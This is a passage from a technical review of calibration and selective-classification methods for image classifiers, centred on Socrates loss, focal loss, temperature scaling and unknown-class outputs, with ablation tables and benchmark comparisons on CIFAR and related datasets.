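| other CIFAR set mixed in | 24.3 | 14.4 | 2.0 |
| changed pixels | 48.9 | 34.1 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50: mild distortion | 23.1 | 1.6 | 3.3 |
| strong distortion | 34.5 | 2.1 | 3.9 |
| other CIFAR set mixed in | 17.8 | 6.1 | 1.5 |
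| changed pixels | 42.1 | 8.8 | 5.5 |

The auxiliary class helps most when the test set includes outliers or deliberately altered images. Temperature scaling applies the same temperature to every image, so it can't lower confidence on outliers without also lowering it on familiar images. However, temperature scaling does better than the auxiliary class with the ResNet on distorted CIFAR-100 images.

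The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the extra class. For ten classes, the second network has about 1,800 parameters, while temperature scaling has one. Shao and colleagues did not test a network of the same size without the extra class. Another flexible method, Dirichlet calibration, did much worse on the CIFAR-10 set with outliers, at 15.9 points, so more parameters alone are probably not enough.

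The method also needs many labelled images from the conditions in which the classifier will be used. Both it and temperature scaling used 30,000 such images per CIFAR test set, far more than are needed to fit a single temperature. In a version that needs fewer labels, Shao and colleagues first trained the second network on mildly distorted images and then adapted it to each new test set with 320 labelled images, plus 200 for choosing settings. With this version, the VGG's ECE on the CIFAR-10 set with outliers was 3.1 points.

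### Why ECE values from different papers can't be ranked together

On CIFAR-10, EOW-Softmax had an ECE of 1.57 points, compared with 4.39 for Socrates loss. But the plain network had an ECE of 6.30 points in Wang and colleagues' tests of EOW-Softmax and 9.09 in Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues' tests of Socrates loss, so part of the difference is not due to the unknown class.

Baselines can differ greatly even for the same architecture and dataset. For the 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling cut the ECE from 16.53 to 1.26 points in Guo and colleagues' experiments and from 10.17 to 2.90 in the Socrates experiments. On CIFAR-10, *OrthoGrad Improves Neural Calibration* (2025) reports a drop from 16.8 to 1.5 points for an ordinarily trained network, while the Socrates paper reports a drop from 9.09 to 4.67. Socrates loss would therefore seem much worse than temperature scaling on CIFAR-10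 if compared with OrthoGrad's scaled baseline, although it is about level with the scaled baseline in its own paper.

Accuracy also differs between papers. The plain 16-layer VGG in the Socrates experiments misclassified 11.5% of the CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 6.8% in Huang and colleagues' tests of Self-Adaptive Training. A network that makes more errors can be more overconfident, so a loss that lowers its calibration error by a given number of points might lower a stronger network's by fewer.

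The number of bins and the size of the test set also affect the measured calibration error. Wang and colleagues used 15 bins and Shao and colleagues used 20, while Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues don't state their number. Suppose a perfectly calibrated classifier gives 10,000 test images confidences close to 0.8, and adaptive ECE divides them into 15 equal bins of about 667 images. By chance alone, the accuracy in a bin differs from its confidence by about 1.2 points on average, so the adaptive ECE is about 1.2 instead of zero. With bins of 100 images, it would be about 3.2.

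With Food-101's 25,250 test images and 15 bins, the same calculation gives about 0.8. Real confidences are more spread out, which lowers this figure somewhat, but much of the 0.82 adaptive ECE that Socrates loss gets there could still be noise.

For networks with an unknown class, calibration scores also depend on whether confidence is raw or renormalised. A fair ranking of EOW-Softmax and Socrates loss would require training both on the same data with the same architecture, then scoring them with the same bins and the same definition of confidence. Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues did not include EOW-Softmax in their comparison.

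## Which parts of Socrates loss matter, and how sensitive is it to its settings?

In Socrates loss, the focal term (1 − p_y)^γ multiplies two parts. One rewards probability on the labelled class and has weight t, the adaptive target. The other rewards probability on the unknown class and has weight β(1 − t). To measure what each component contributes, Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues removed them in turn and trained networks on CIFAR-100 with the rest of the loss. The table gives validation ECE in percentage points after 300 epochs, with accuracy in brackets, all averaged over five runs.

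| Loss | VGG-16 | ResNet-110 |
|---|---|---|
| Full Socrates loss | 3.31 (71.7) | 2.64 (78.4) |
| No focal term on the unknown part | 3.90 (72.1) | 3.01 (78.5) |
| No β | 4.52 (72.0) | 5.14 (78.0) |
| No adaptive target | 7.43 (72.1) | 7.62 (77.8) |
| No focal term on the unknown part, no β | 8.93 (71.7) | 6.39 (76.1) |
| No focal term on the labelled part | 11.83 (72.4) | 8.29 (78.9) |
| No focal term on either part | 11.85 (72.6) | 9.27 (78.2) |
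| No focal term on either part, no β | 11.87 (66.5) | 8.06 (76.2) |
| No focal term on the labelled part, no β | 12.73 (72.5) | 9.23 (78.2) |
| Plain cross-entropy | 13.01 (72.4) | 9.51 (78.8) |

The focal term matters most. Without it, the ECE more than triples for both networks. Nearly all of this effect comes from the labelled part, where the focal term works as it does in ordinary focal loss. Removing it from the unknown part alone raises the ECE by only 0.6 and 0.4 points.

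In the rows without β, β is set to 1 for every image, which strengthens the push towards the unknown class. Removing the focal term from the unknown part as well strengthens the push further, and the ECE rises to 8.93 and 6.39. These rows therefore suggest that a strong push harms calibration, but they don't show whether a weak push is better than none.

### How much does the unknown class contribute?

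A separate test of the momentum α on the VGG includes a setting without any push toward the unknown class. With α = 1, the target t stays at 1, so the unknown part of the loss has zero weight throughout training. The network still has its extra output, but training only ever lowers it. The ECE was 3.37 points and the accuracy 71.65%, compared with 3.31 points and 71.74% for the full loss. The ECE had a standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.4 points across runs, so there is no measurable difference.

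Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues prefer α = 0.999 because calibration was steadier with it. At the four epochs they report from 150 onwards, the ECE stayed between 3.29 and 3.31 points, while with α = 1 it ranged from 3.32 to 3.88. These changes are about as large as the variation between runs.

With α = 1, Socrates loss is simply focal loss on a network with an idle output. Yet the row "no adaptive target", which Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues describe as equivalent to focal loss, has an ECE of 7.43 instead of about 3.4. The likely reason is a different γ. They say that they kept the settings of the full loss, which were γ = 2 for the VGG and γ = 1 for the ResNet. But the row is almost identical to the validation results of their separately tuned focal-loss baseline, which used other values:

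| Network | "No adaptive target" row | Focal-loss baseline | γ in the baseline | γ in Socrates loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 7.43 (72.08) | 7.44 (72.07) | 1 | 2 |
| ResNet-110 | 7.62 (77.77) | 7.62 (77.76) | 3 | 1 |

The row with neither focal term nor β matches the Self-Adaptive Training baseline just as closely. On the VGG, its accuracy even drops after epoch 200, as the baseline's does. The baseline's targets start to move at that point, but nothing in the Socrates settings changes. Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues cite the low final accuracy as evidence that the focal term and β are necessary. However, the VGG kept an accuracy of 72.5% without β and with the focal term only on the unknown part, so the baseline's settings are a more likely cause.

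If these rows are the baselines, Socrates loss and focal loss were compared at different values of γ. We can partly correct for this, because Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues also trained the VGG with Socrates loss at γ = 1. At equal γ, then, the adaptive target and the unknown class together lower the ECE by about 0.6 points, from 7.43 to 6.86. Raising γ from 1 to 2 lowers it by another 3.5 points.

The ResNet baseline with γ = 3 was underconfident, and the cross-entropy network was probably overconfident, as such networks usually are. Some γ between 0 and 3 should therefore calibrate the ResNet much better than either, without an unknown class.

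A vision transformer trained from scratch on CIFAR-100 is another example. The search for good settings ended at α = 1 and γ = 4, so the "Socrates" network was again a focal-loss network with an idle output. Its test ECE was 4.10 points, compared with 8.87 for the focal-loss baseline, which used γ = 2 after a search that went no higher than 3.

The search for the VGG's focal-loss baseline included γ = 2, so if focal loss alone reaches an ECE of about 3.4 at that setting, it is odd that γ = 1 was selected. Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues judged models by accuracy as well as ECE, and the γ = 1 network may have been more accurate. Alternatively, an idle output might itself affect training.

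Training both networks with ordinary focal loss and 100 outputs would settle this, using γ = 2 for the VGG, γ = 1 for the ResNet, and the same seeds and schedule as before. An ECE near 3.4 for the VGG would mean that the unknown class adds nothing measurable to its calibration, while an ECE near 7 would mean that the extra output matters even when idle. The ResNet also needs a run with α = 1, since removing β hurt it more than it hurt the VGG.

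Without the focal term, Socrates loss has an ECE 1.2 points below cross-entropy's on the VGG and 0.2 points below it on the ResNet. Adding the focal term lowers ECE by a further 8.5 and 6.6 points, respectively. These results are for CIFAR-100 with α = 0.999, which gives the unknown part little weight. The chosen settings for CIFAR-10 and SVHN give it more weight, but there are no ablations on those datasets.

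### Other versions of β

Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues tried two more versions of β on the VGG. One sets β to 0.25 when a wrong known class is at least as probable as the labelled class, and to zero otherwise. This gave an ECE of 4.05 points, between those of the full loss and the version without β.

The other version subtracts p_u from the largest probability among only the wrong known classes. It gave an ECE of 3.45 and an accuracy of 72.10%. If the code replaces negative values with zero, as the stated range of 0 to 1 for β requires, this formula is identical to the original. The gaps of 0.14 points in ECE and 0.36 points in accuracy would then be noise, as would a gap of 0.88 points in ECE at epoch 75. If the code allows negative values, this version pushes p_u down once "unknown" is more probable than every wrong known class.

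The benefit of β also depends on when training stops. At epoch 150, the VGG trained without β had an ECE of 2.83 points, slightly lower than the 3.29 with the full loss. Its ECE became the higher of the two only later, as 1 − t grew and gave the unknown part more weight.

### Why the focal term changes calibration

The theory of focal loss explains why γ has such a large effect. Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation* that a network which minimises focal loss ranks the classes correctly, so in the ideal case it loses no accuracy. But its probabilities are generally wrong for any γ above zero. When its highest probability is between 0.5 and 1, that probability is too low. Below 0.5, it can also be too high, mainly when there are many classes and γ is small.

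They also found an exact correction, which divides each probability by its value of g, the factor by which focal loss multiplies the gradient of cross-entropy, and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose a network trained with γ = 2 gives two classes probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The values of g are 0.405 and 0.800, so the divisions give 1.48 and 0.50. Rescaling these gives 0.75 and 0.25, so the network's corrected confidence is 0.75 rather than 0.6.

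Real networks don't reach this ideal, because they overfit and become overconfident. Charoenphakdee and colleagues suggest that the two errors may cancel at some value of γ, and their CIFAR-10 experiments support this. The best γ was 0 for an 8-layer ResNet, 1 for a 20-layer one and 2 for a 110-layer one. It rose to 3 when they trained the 110-layer network on a tenth of the images. Larger networks and smaller datasets lead to more overfitting, which calls for a larger γ.

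A network that is not overconfident gains nothing from this cancellation. Focal loss did worse than cross-entropy on most of 30 further datasets. On SVHN, which has many training images, focal loss also failed to improve calibration, and Socrates loss did worse than cross-entropy.

Komisarenko and Kull (2024), in *Improving Calibration by Relating Focal Loss, Temperature Scaling, and Properness*, compare temperature scaling with the sharpening of probabilities that is built into focal loss. With two classes, this sharpening is almost the same as temperature scaling with

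1/T ≈ 0.95 γ + 0.85

With two classes and γ = 2, the closest temperature T is about 0.36, and the two sets of probabilities differ by less than 0.001. The match is looser with more classes. At the same γ, T is about 0.46 with three classes and 0.56 with four, and at high γ the probabilities can differ by 8 percentage points. Komisarenko and Kull don't give a fit for 100 classes.

The sharpening happens only inside the loss, so the network is underconfident on its training data. Networks trained with cross-entropy often need a temperature of 2 to 2.5 on new images. Komisarenko and Kull assume that overfitting is equally strong under focal loss. If so, a built-in temperature of 0.4 to 0.5 roughly cancels the effect of overfitting, because the two temperatures multiply to about 1.

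Their experiments with a 50-layer ResNet show the same pattern. The table gives the temperature that minimised the ECE on validation images. A value above 1 means the network was overconfident, and a value below 1 means it was underconfident.

| Training loss | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 1.72 | 1.45 | 1.40 |
| Focal loss, γ = 1 | 1.13 | 1.15 | 1.20 |
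| Focal loss, γ = 3 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Focal loss, γ = 7 | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.85 |

On all three datasets, the best temperature crosses 1 between γ = 1 and γ = 3. Choosing γ on validation images is therefore much like fitting a temperature, except that each value of γ requires a new training run. This similarity may be why Socrates loss and temperature scaling performed about equally well on the test sets.

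Zhou, Gruber and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration*, argue that minimising calibration error is closely linked to selective classification, and that a loss that concentrates on low-confidence predictions improves calibration. Focal loss also gives more weight to such predictions.

### Choosing γ

Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues trained the VGG on CIFAR-100 with five values of γ, keeping α at 0.999. The table gives the validation ECE at four points in training and the final accuracy.

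| | γ = 0 | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 | γ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, epoch 50 | 2.10 | 3.17 | 5.64 | 8.32 | 10.60 |
| ECE, epoch 100 | 5.19 | 1.78 | 5.06 | 8.71 | 12.83 |
| ECE, epoch 150 | 8.83 | 4.15 | 3.29 | 7.74 | 11.32 |
| ECE, epoch 300 | 11.85 | 6.86 | 3.31 | 5.46 | 9.37 |
| Accuracy (%), epoch 300 | 72.6 | 72.1 | 71.7 | 71.5 | 70.9 |

Accuracy falls slowly as γ rises, by 1.7 points over the whole range. The final ECE falls until γ = 2 and then rises, which would happen if the network went from overconfident to underconfident. Choosing γ = 1 instead of 2 doubles the ECE.

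The best γ also depends on how long training lasts. It is 0 at epoch 50, 1 at epoch 100 and 2 from epoch 150 onwards. Longer training makes a network more confident, which worsens calibration at low γ but eventually improves it at high γ, presumably because those networks start out underconfident. Someone who shortens the training schedule would have to choose γ again.

Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues tuned γ for the full loss and used the same value for the ablated variants, which might have done better with a different one. Differences of a point or less between variants could disappear if γ were tuned for each one.

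Mukhoti and colleagues warned that training fails when γ is 7 or more, because the gradients almost vanish once the correct class reaches a probability of about 0.5, while the predictions are still ambiguous. At γ = 7, the factor g is only 0.05 at that probability. Komisarenko and Kull did train networks with γ = 7, but they were less accurate than networks trained with cross-entropy (93.1% versus 95.0% on CIFAR-10, and 76.3% versus 77.6% on CIFAR-100).

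### Choosing α

After n updates with momentum α, the original label's share of the target t is α^n. The table shows how fast this share fades and how the VGG performed with γ = 2.

| α | Label's share after 10 epochs | Label's share after 300 epochs | Accuracy (%) | ECE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 34.76 | 14.63 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.00 | 58.14 | 10.01 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 71.29 | 4.51 |
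| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 71.74 | 3.31 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 71.65 | 3.37 |

When α is low, the targets move away from the labels before the network has learned from them, as probably happened to Self-Adaptive Training on Food-101. If the correct class stayed at a probability of 0.01 for ten epochs, α = 0.8 would lower its target to about 0.12. The class would then have little weight, so the network would learn it slowly, which would keep the target low.

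This shifts probability to the unknown class. If β is 0.1, only the labelled and unknown classes have any probability, and the focal term is left out, the loss pulls p_u towards 0.43 when t is 0.12 and towards 0.001 when t is 0.99. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from images on which "unknown" is the top output. In the actual runs, accuracy at epoch 25 was 4.7% with α = 0.8 and 35.2% with α = 0.999.

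Huang and colleagues anticipated this problem in Self-Adaptive Training. They note that early predictions are inaccurate and can be unstable when training alters the images at random, for example by cropping them. When training on noisy labels, they therefore keep the original labels for the first 60 epochs by default, before averaging begins. Socrates loss has no warm-up, so only a high α protects the labels from these early predictions.

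The best α was 0.8 on CIFAR-10 and 0.9 on SVHN. With ten classes, a network probably recognises most training images within a few epochs, so its predictions are already good when they replace the labels. But an α of 0.8 would halve the accuracy on CIFAR-100, so it is hard to recommend one default for new data.

Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues describe Socrates loss as having low sensitivity to its settings. Accuracy varies little with γ, and both accuracy and calibration vary little when α is between 0.999 and 1. But calibration is sensitive to γ, and both measures are sensitive to α at low values.

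### Unstable and failed runs

One argument for Socrates loss is that it stays the same throughout training. Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues compared it with two methods that can change their loss partway through, Self-Adaptive Training and the contrastive method CCL-SC. They report that both methods' loss curves spiked at the change and their ECE fluctuated at the same time.

A spike in the loss isn't harmful in itself. CCL-SC adds a second term to its loss, so the total can jump even if the predictions stay the same. It finished with slightly higher accuracy on CIFAR-100 than Socrates loss with both the VGG and the ResNet, though its calibration was much worse. The VGG's drop in accuracy under Self-Adaptive Training is stronger evidence that changing the loss can do damage.

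Switching losses during training doesn't explain every failure. Self-Adaptive Training had no warm-up on Food-101, so the runs that failed there never switched losses. They used a momentum of 0.9, and Socrates loss also did badly on CIFAR-100 with that value.

The cause of the failed CCL-SC runs on SVHN is less clear. The second loss term was added at epoch 150, and the networks may or may not have learned to classify the digits by then. Focal loss, FLSD and meta-calibration use the same loss throughout training, yet they also had failed runs on SVHN. Their average loss curves were nearly flat, which suggests that the failed networks hardly learned. Focal loss and FLSD were also unstable on Food-101, where their losses rose in the final epochs.

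Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues report no run times, because run length varied with the resources available on the shared supercomputer they used. A single run should take about as long as ordinary training, since the method adds only one output and one stored number per image. Searching for settings takes far more computation, up to 160 training runs of 300 epochs for one combination of dataset and network.

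## Does an unknown class help a model separate right answers from wrong ones?

A classifier that withholds its doubtful answers needs a score that is higher for right answers than for wrong ones, and good calibration does not guarantee one. Suppose three classifiers each get 80 of the same 100 images right. Classifier A gives every answer a confidence of 0.80. B and C each split the images into an easy half, with 49 right answers, and a hard half, with 31, but the two report different confidences.

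| Classifier | Confidence, easy half | Confidence, hard half | ECE (points) | Error rate when answering half the images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 20% |
| B | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0 | 2% |
| C | 1.00 | 0.90 | 15 | 2% |

A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for choosing which half of the inputs to answer. C is badly overconfident, but its confidence is as useful as B's for making that choice.

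### Risk, coverage and ranking

Coverage is the share of images the classifier answers at a given score threshold, and selective risk is the error rate on those answers. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) traces the study of the trade-off between the two to El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), and the use of softmax confidence as the score in deep networks to Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017). Any classifier can lower its risk by refusing most inputs, as Hasan and colleagues point out, so a risk figure means little without the coverage. At zero coverage the risk is undefined, and *ShiftGuard* (2026) warns against recording it as zero.

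The risk–coverage curve plots selective risk at every coverage. The area under it, AURC, is the average of those risks, so lower is better. Suppose a classifier's five answers, from most to least confident, are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. The risk is 0 after the first and second answers, then 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5, so the AURC is 19.7%. If both wrong answers came last, it would be 13.0%.

AURC depends on accuracy as well as ranking, but AUROC depends only on ranking. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so a random score gets 50%. In the example, five of the six pairs are in the correct order, so the AUROC is 83%.

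AURC can improve while AUROC gets worse. If the classifier corrects the last answer in the list and changes nothing else, AURC improves from 19.7% to 15.7%, but AUROC falls to 50% because the one remaining mistake is in the middle of the list. We need both measures to tell whether an unknown class improves the ranking or just the accuracy.

### The unknown probability or the ordinary confidence?

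A network with an unknown class has two obvious scores for separating right answers from wrong ones. One is the probability of the unknown class, p_u, which Deep Gamblers uses. The other is the network's confidence in the most probable known class.

Feng and colleagues found in 2023 that, in networks trained with Deep Gamblers or Self-Adaptive Training, ranking images by the classification scores worked better than ranking them by the learned abstention score. The advantage held at every coverage and on every dataset they used, and it required no extra computation. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) interprets this to mean that the gains from learned rejection can come from a stronger classifier rather than from better decisions about what to reject. It reports the same pattern in language models, where training to abstain mostly improved the answers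 themselves.

Theory gives some reason to expect this result. By Chow's rule, the best possible score is q, the true probability that the predicted class is right. When q is above 0.5, an ideal Deep Gamblers network with a payoff of 2 gives its top class a probability of 2q − 1 and the unknown class a probability p_u of 2 − 2q. The two scores rank images identically, so p_u can match the raw confidence but not beat it.

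For the Deep Abstaining Classifier (DAC), p_u is worse even in the ideal case, because it depends on the entropy of the class probabilities. Suppose one photograph has true class probabilities of 0.60, 0.40 and 0, and another has 0.65, 0.175 and 0.175. The answer for the second photograph is more likely to be right, but its entropy is higher. With an abstention penalty of 0.4, p_u is 0.41 for the first photograph and 0.55 for the second, so the DAC would abstain on the second photograph before the first.

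The extra class may still improve the network during training, after which the user can ignore p_u and rank answers by confidence.

Softmax confidence also has a weakness, because its ranking of images depends on the scale of the logits, as *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* points out. Suppose one image has logits of 1, 0 and −9, which give a confidence of 0.73, and another has logits of 1.5, 0 and 0, which give 0.69. Doubling all the logits raises the confidences to 0.88 and 0.91, which reverses the order. Temperature scaling can therefore change which images a classifier answers, even though it never changes the predicted classes. The paper proposes scores based on the margins between raw logits. These scores rank the images in the same order after any such rescaling.

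### The case for learned abstention

The evidence for a learned score comes mainly from comparisons with ordinary networks. On CIFAR-10 at 95% coverage, Huang and colleagues report error rates of 4.55% for an ordinary network with its predictions ranked by softmax confidence, 3.49% for Deep Gamblers and 3.37% for Self-Adaptive Training.

At 95% coverage, a classifier withholds 500 of the 10,000 test answers. We calculate that about 247 of the answers withheld by the ordinary network were wrong, compared with 280 for Deep Gamblers and 285 for Self-Adaptive Training. The two abstaining networks withheld more wrong answers even though they made fewer mistakes in total, which means they ranked their answers better at this threshold as well as being more accurate overall.

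However, these rows differ in both the network and the score. The training code may differ too, because Huang and colleagues copied the figures for rival methods from the original papers. Feng and colleagues' comparison suggests that an abstaining network's own softmax confidence would have caught at least as many mistakes as p_u did.

The case for a learned score is strongest when the errors follow a pattern that ordinary training hides, as in the DAC experiment with randomised monkey labels. Standard benchmarks such as CIFAR-10 contain few such patterns.

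### Calibration methods can make errors harder to detect

Results for other calibration methods suggest that an unknown class may not help to identify mistakes, even if it improves calibration. In *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) trained networks with several techniques known to improve calibration and ranked the answers by confidence. The table gives AURC in per cent, with AUROC in brackets, averaged over three runs. A Wide ResNet has more features per layer than an ordinary ResNet.

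| Training | CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy | 0.99 (90.8) | 0.49 (93.2) | 9.39 (85.0) | 5.20 (87.8) |
| Mixup | 1.51 (86.9) | 0.62 (91.2) | 9.50 (84.0) | 5.05 (87.5) |
| Label smoothing | 2.45 (81.9) | 1.67 (85.3) | 11.12 (82.9) | 5.83 (86.8) |
| Focal loss | 1.07 (90.7) | 0.69 (91.9) | 9.66 (84.2) | 5.45 (86.9) |

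On CIFAR-10 with the ResNet-110, mixup cut the ECE from 4.14 to 2.97 points and focal loss cut it to 1.60, but neither improved the ranking. Label smoothing hurt the ranking most. A ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet showed a similar pattern.

The harm varies with the threshold. At the threshold where the ResNet-110 keeps 95% of its right answers on CIFAR-10, it also keeps 45% of its wrong ones after plain training and 41% after mixup. Mixup's AUROC is still lower, so most of the damage must be among the more confident answers, which people rely on when they can tolerate very few errors.

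A likely cause is that these methods lower confidence in right answers too. Mixup and label smoothing improved overall ECE but worsened calibration on correctly classified images, and label smoothing increased the overlap between the confidences of right and wrong answers.

The results for focal loss matter most here because the focal term accounts for most of the calibration gain from Socrates loss. Focal loss did slightly worse than cross-entropy on every network in the table. The difference is within run-to-run variation for the ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 but well outside it for the Wide ResNet on the same data.

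Temperature scaling did not help either. When Zhu and colleagues fitted the temperature on validation images, error detection became slightly worse. Even when they chose the best temperature using the test images, the improvement was negligible.

Singh, Bay and Mirabile (2021), in *Unified Evaluation Of Neural Network Calibration & Refinement*, had found much the same with a 16-layer VGG. On CIFAR-100, label smoothing cut the ECE from 19.1 to 5.8 points, but AUROC fell from 85.2% to 81.5%. They also tested a correctness ranking loss, which trains the network to be more confident about images it has classified correctly more often during training. This improved both measures over the baseline, raising AUROC to 88.1% and lowering the ECE to 12.5 points, but reduced accuracy by about half a point.

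Singh and colleagues also derive a linear relation in which a higher AUROC lowers the ECE, assuming an overconfident network and a single confidence bin. This relation can't hold in general, so the experiments are better evidence than the formula. With one bin, an overconfident network's ECE is its mean confidence minus its accuracy. Swapping the confidences of a right answer and a wrong one changes the AUROC but not the mean confidence or the accuracy, so the ECE stays the same.

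Like the ranking loss, the adaptive target in Socrates loss keeps track of how well the network has done on each image in the past. This might improve the ranking, but with a momentum of 0.999 the target changes so slowly that any effect would probably be small.

### Training with outliers

Training on outliers can also make a network's mistakes harder to detect. The OpenMix experiments include both Outlier Exposure, with its uniform target, and several versions with an extra class. These are the results for a 110-layer ResNet, again with AURC in per cent and AUROC in brackets:

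| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy | 0.95 (90.1) | 8.91 (84.9) |
| Outlier Exposure | 1.01 (90.0) | 10.31 (83.8) |
| Extra class, unblended outliers | 0.96 (91.2) | 9.43 (85.5) |
| Blended outliers, uniform target | 1.24 (87.1) | 9.99 (82.5) |
| RegMixup, no outliers | 0.79 (89.4) | 7.58 (84.8) |
| OpenMix | 0.63 (92.1) | 7.38 (85.8) |

Outlier Exposure did worse than plain training on both datasets. When the threshold was set to keep 95% of a Wide ResNet's right answers on CIFAR-10, 39% of its wrong answers also passed, compared with 30% under plain training. Zhu and colleagues found that Outlier Exposure reduced confidence in correct answers and packed the images of each class more tightly in feature space. They argue that this helps to separate outliers from known images but removes information about which known images are difficult.

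Training the extra class on unblended outliers improved AUROC by 1.0 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.6 on CIFAR-100, but accuracy fell, so AURC stayed level on CIFAR-10 and got worse on CIFAR-100. Feng and colleagues saw the opposite pattern in losses that don't use outliers, where the benefit came from a better classifier.

OpenMix improved both measures, and accuracy alone doesn't explain the gain. RegMixup was slightly more accurate than OpenMix on both datasets, but OpenMix's AUROC was 2.7 points higher on CIFAR-10 and 1.0 point higher on CIFAR-100. The extra class also seems necessary, because AUROC was 5.0 points lower on CIFAR-10 and 3.3 points lower on CIFAR-100 when the blended outliers had a uniform target instead. This is the best evidence here that an unknown class can help a network separate right answers from wrong ones.

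The unknown class helps OpenMix through its effect on training. At test time, OpenMix uses only the K known classes and takes the highest of their probabilities as its confidence score, without using p_u, the probability of the unknown class.

OpenMix still helped under harder conditions. It raised AUROC from 73.3% to 80.4% on CIFAR-10 images with severe corruption, averaged over 15 corruption types. On a version of CIFAR-10 with very uneven class sizes, adding OpenMix to an existing method for such data lowered AURC from 6.2% to 3.8%, partly because accuracy rose from 79.0% to 83.6%.

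A method without an unknown class or outliers does about as well, however. FMFP, which the same research group developed, looks for flat minima, meaning network weights that can change a little without raising the loss much. The table gives AURC on CIFAR-10 in per cent:

| Training | ResNet-110 | Wide ResNet | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMix | 0.63 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| FMFP | 0.53 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
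| Both together | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.36 |

FMFP matches or beats OpenMix on all three networks, but combining them works better than using either alone, so they evidently don't just duplicate each other.

### One score for mistakes and outliers

A deployed classifier should withhold its answer both when it has misclassified an image from a known class and when the image belongs to none of the classes it was trained on. Scores that work for one purpose often fail at the other. On a plain ResNet-110 trained on CIFAR-10, the highest raw logit, a popular score for outlier detection, detected mistakes with an AUROC of 85.0%, compared with 90.1% for softmax confidence. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) reports that many popular outlier detection methods and many calibration methods make mistakes harder to detect.

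Zhu and colleagues cite several studies that found no existing method good at both detecting wrong answers and rejecting outliers. They present OpenMix as an exception. It improved on the plain network at both tasks but remained far behind Outlier Exposure at rejecting outliers. A system could use p_u from a network trained on outliers to reject unfamiliar inputs, and the confidence over the known classes to reject doubtful answers. That would need two thresholds, and a fair test would have to include both outliers and misclassified inputs from the known classes.

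*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) lists softmax confidence as a popular method, alongside Deep Gamblers, Self-Adaptive Training and ensembles, which combine several networks or several stages of one training run.

### Socrates loss has not had this test

Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues left selective classification to future work, and their accuracy and ECE figures don't measure it. They tested CCL-SC, which Wu and colleagues designed for selective classification in 2024, but only for accuracy and calibration. Its high ECE on CIFAR-100 doesn't show whether it succeeds at selective classification, or whether Socrates loss would do better.

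A test of Socrates loss would have to compare p_u with both raw and renormalised confidence, because the two kinds of confidence can also rank images differently. Suppose the network gives one photograph a probability of 0.50 for "cat" and 0.20 for "unknown", and another 0.45 for "cat" and 0.40 for "unknown". By raw confidence, the model should answer the first photograph before the second. Renormalising changes the confidences to 0.63 and 0.75, which reverses the order.

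As with calibration, the comparison also needs a focal-loss network with the same γ but no unknown class, to show whether that class is responsible for any improvement in ranking.

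## Does the approach carry over to pre-trained models?

Most of the evidence so far comes from small networks that started with random weights. People now usually start from a large model already trained on millions of images. They fine-tune it by replacing its last layer with one for their own classes and continuing to train it on their own data.

Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues tried Socrates loss both ways on CIFAR-100 with a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and learns how they relate.

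### One architecture, two starting points

The first version trained from random weights for 300 epochs. The second was pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, which has about 21,000 classes, and then on the 1,000-class ImageNet. Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues gave it a new last layer and fine-tuned the whole network for 50 epochs, with a learning rate ten times lower for the old layers than for the new one. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, with its standard deviation over five runs, and ECE in percentage points.

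| Training | From scratch: accuracy | ECE | Fine-tuned: accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socrates loss | 49.1 ± 3.2 | 4.10 | 91.8 ± 0.1 | 5.30 |
| CCL-SC | 47.6 ± 5.2 | 11.66 | 92.5 ± 0.1 | 0.64 |
| FLSD | 49.1 ± 4.2 | 10.58 | 77.2 ± 18.7 | 1.68 |
| Self-Adaptive Training | 42.8 ± 0.8 | 21.91 | 71.3 ± 19.0 | 1.46 |
| Focal loss | 48.3 ± 5.2 | 8.87 | 69.1 ± 20.7 | 6.55 |
| Meta-calibration | 45.1 ± 9.0 | 6.65 | 62.5 ± 26.9 | 1.60 |
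| Brier loss | 42.9 ± 0.7 | 2.09 | 58.6 ± 22.0 | 7.08 |
| Plain cross-entropy | 49.0 ± 4.8 | 16.42 | 71.0 ± 19.2 | 1.49 |
| Plain, then temperature scaling | 48.4 ± 5.3 | 1.83 | 74.5 ± 20.2 | 7.60 |
| Socrates, then vector scaling | 47.9 ± 3.7 | 2.43 | 91.5 ± 0.1 | 1.77 |

CIFAR-100 has too few images to train a vision transformer well from scratch, and no method reached 50% accuracy. Socrates loss had a lower ECE than every other training method except Brier loss, but this isn't evidence that the unknown class helps, because the chosen momentum α was 1, which switches off the unknown term. Plain training followed by temperature scaling had less than half the calibration error of Socrates loss at about the same accuracy.

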